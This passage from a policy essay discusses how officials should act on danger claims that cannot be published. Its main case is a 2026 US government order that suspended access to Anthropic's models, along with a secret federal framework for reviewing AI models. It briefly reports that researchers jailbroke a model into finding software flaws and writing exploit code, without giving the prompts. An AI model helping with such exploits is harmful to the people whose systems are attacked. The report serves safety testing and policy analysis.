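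The directors could have taken the less drastic step of suspending Altman for thirty days and hiring an outside firm to examine their evidence before they made a final decision. Employees might still have protested, but they would have known who was reviewing the evidence and when to expect a decision. The firm that eventually reviewed it worked for a new board that came in with Altman's return, so people who distrusted that board had reason to discount the summary of the review too.

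### The order against Anthropic in June 2026

In 2026, the US government acted on a larger scale for reasons it did not disclose. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and gave Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to selected security partners. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter barring it from giving foreign nationals access to either model without an export licence. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone.

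In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that Lutnick's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Officials had given the company only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Just Security pointed out that the government did not at first publish the order, its reasons or its legal basis.

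The official reason became public when journalists obtained the letter. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. But he didn't explain which military uses he meant, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* The licence requirement applied "until further notice", and Lutnick threatened prompt criminal and civil penalties for breaking it.

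On 18 June, four members of Congress sent Lutnick questions that anyone facing a secret order might ask. In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), released by Representative Sam Liccardo's office, they asked what the factual basis for the order was, who carried out the technical tests, whether other available models could do the same things, whether Anthropic had been able to fix the problem first, and what would persuade the department to lift the restriction. They offered to hear the answers in a classified meeting if necessary. One of them, Jay Obernolte, introduced the FRONTIER Act five weeks later.

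Lutnick let more than 100 approved American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, and withdrew the whole order on 30 June. His only explanation, in a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, was that his department had evaluated the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

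Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the fullest public account of the evidence. Amazon researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models. Many less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the code, including the much weaker Haiku 4.5. Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless requests.

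If these tests are right, the Amazon report was a poor reason to withdraw Fable 5, because an attacker could have used another model. Anthropic obviously wanted this result, but it named the models it had tested, so anyone with access to the report could repeat the comparison. Officials might still have had other evidence. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks". S&P Global (2026) reports that he said another part of the Commerce Department was responsible for such assessments. He also acknowledged that no other department had reviewed the order, since the rules did not require it.

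Outsiders therefore could not tell whether officials had overreacted to a weak report, had better evidence that they could not show, or wanted to punish Anthropic. The last explanation was plausible because the Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. One commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspected that officials were not seriously frightened of the model.

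This history made the government's order weaker evidence of danger. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and that an impartial department would issue such an order with probability 0.5 if the model were dangerous and 0.1 if it were not. The order would then raise the outsider's estimate to 36%. If the feud raises the probability of an order against a safe model to 0.3, the same order raises the estimate only to 16%. An official with a known grudge against a company therefore has more need than other officials to let someone independent see the evidence, even when the danger is real.

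### A review process with secret rules

On 2 June, ten days before the order, President Trump had told federal agencies to create a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release. Officials finished it around the start of August. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that they did not plan to publish it and would share the details only with participating companies.

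Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. The group also wanted to know which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government was relying on (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The government soon released 132 pages of records, but the AI researcher Gary Marcus said they revealed very little. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to four kinds of document.

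On 30 October, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the list the office supplied instead, which includes the seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The office withheld the framework under exemptions for classified information, information covered by other secrecy laws, and privileged internal discussions. It said it could not separate out any part of the 60 pages for release. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the refusal came despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy.

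The government is withholding the rule itself, which is harder to defend than the secrecy about Fable 5. A public rule can justify keeping facts secret, as with unannounced police raids. Parts of this rule may need protection, such as the questions officials use to test whether a model can help with a weapon. But an attacker would gain little from knowing which models the process covers, how long a review lasts, or how a developer can challenge the result.

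Calling the process "voluntary" does not remove the need for an explanation either. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has tools to limit the spread of their models if they don't follow the process. Two weeks after the order against Anthropic, OpenAI restricted the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* accepts that the government may need to restrict a model temporarily, and that the action in June may have been legitimate. It argues that Congress should allow such restrictions only with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts.

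### Rules for acting before the reasons are public

Someone who cannot yet check an argument should look first for a step that she can reverse. Suppose that cancelling the university project would lose $10 million worth of useful research, and that going ahead would do $20 million worth of harm if the researcher is right. The grants officer can also hold the money for two months, at a cost of $500,000, while an independent reader examines her argument. If the reader is as accurate as the public critics in the earlier example, and the officer follows the reader's verdict, the average costs are:

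| Decision | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Go ahead now | $7.1 million |
| Cancel now | $10 million |
| Hold the money and ask a reader | $5.7 million |

The officer would be wrong either to cancel on the researcher's word or to ignore her. Holding the money is better because he can then cancel only if her argument survives scrutiny. A company might take a similarly reversible step by delaying a release, or by stopping a training run while keeping the saved model. An official might limit a model to existing customers before deciding whether to ban it altogether.

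A reversible step can become permanent if nobody revisits it, so it needs an expiry date. In this example, holding the money is worthwhile only if it costs less than about $1.9 million, an amount the cost would reach in nearly eight months at the same rate. The officer should therefore set a much earlier date, after which he pays unless somebody gives him a new reason not to. Lutnick's order had no expiry date, so Anthropic and its customers had to wait for him to change his mind, and he had not told them what would make him do so.

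The independent reader should have no stake in the answer and enough expertise to find a mistake. For a company's internal evidence, an embedded evaluator may be the quickest choice. For a government order, the reader should come from outside the department that issued it, such as a judge or members of Congress with technical advisers and security clearances. Anyone relying on the unpublished argument should promise at the start to publish the reader's name, instructions and verdict.

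Finally, the person who acts should write down their reasons at the time and set a date for releasing them. Otherwise they could easily change their account later to make it look better. The researcher could give a sealed copy of her argument to a lawyer and publish its cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the text. When she releases the argument, anyone can compute the code again to check whether the text has changed. If part of it is too dangerous to release, she can seal that part separately and publish the rest. Over time, such records would also show how often people who make secret claims are right, giving the officer evidence to use in place of his guess of 0.1.

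The strongest objection to this caution is that waiting for proof may be fatal. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*. The night before its launch in 1986, engineers including Roger Boisjoly warned that cold weather might make the seals in the booster rockets fail. Managers launched anyway, and all seven astronauts died. The engineers could not prove that the seals would fail, and they had no large trials from which to calculate a precise probability. When the possible harm is enormous, weak evidence should be enough to make people investigate, and the decision to carry on as planned also needs a reason.

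This is right, and it is why the rules let the officer stop the money at 36% rather than wait for 71%. But Boisjoly and his colleagues showed the managers their data. A low bar for arguments that nobody can see would be much easier to exploit, because anybody could halt any project by claiming to know of a large enough disaster. *Big Bang, Low Bar* responds to a similar worry by arguing that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny. That answers people who dismiss the danger as negligible, but it does not help an official tell a real secret argument from an invented one. If secret claims reliably stopped rival projects, more people would make them without good reason, and officials would have less reason to believe each one.

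The objection is strongest when a temporary halt expires before anyone can finish checking the argument, as might happen if a company delays handing over its records until the sixty days are up. An official should then be able to extend the halt once, after telling the public who caused the delay and what the independent reader still needs to see. Some decisions also cannot wait for a reader. If a developer releases a model's weights tomorrow, anyone can copy them and nobody can recall them, but a developer who waits can still release them next month. In such cases, a short halt based on a credible but unpublished warning is reasonable, provided that the person who asks for it gives the argument to an independent reader the same day.
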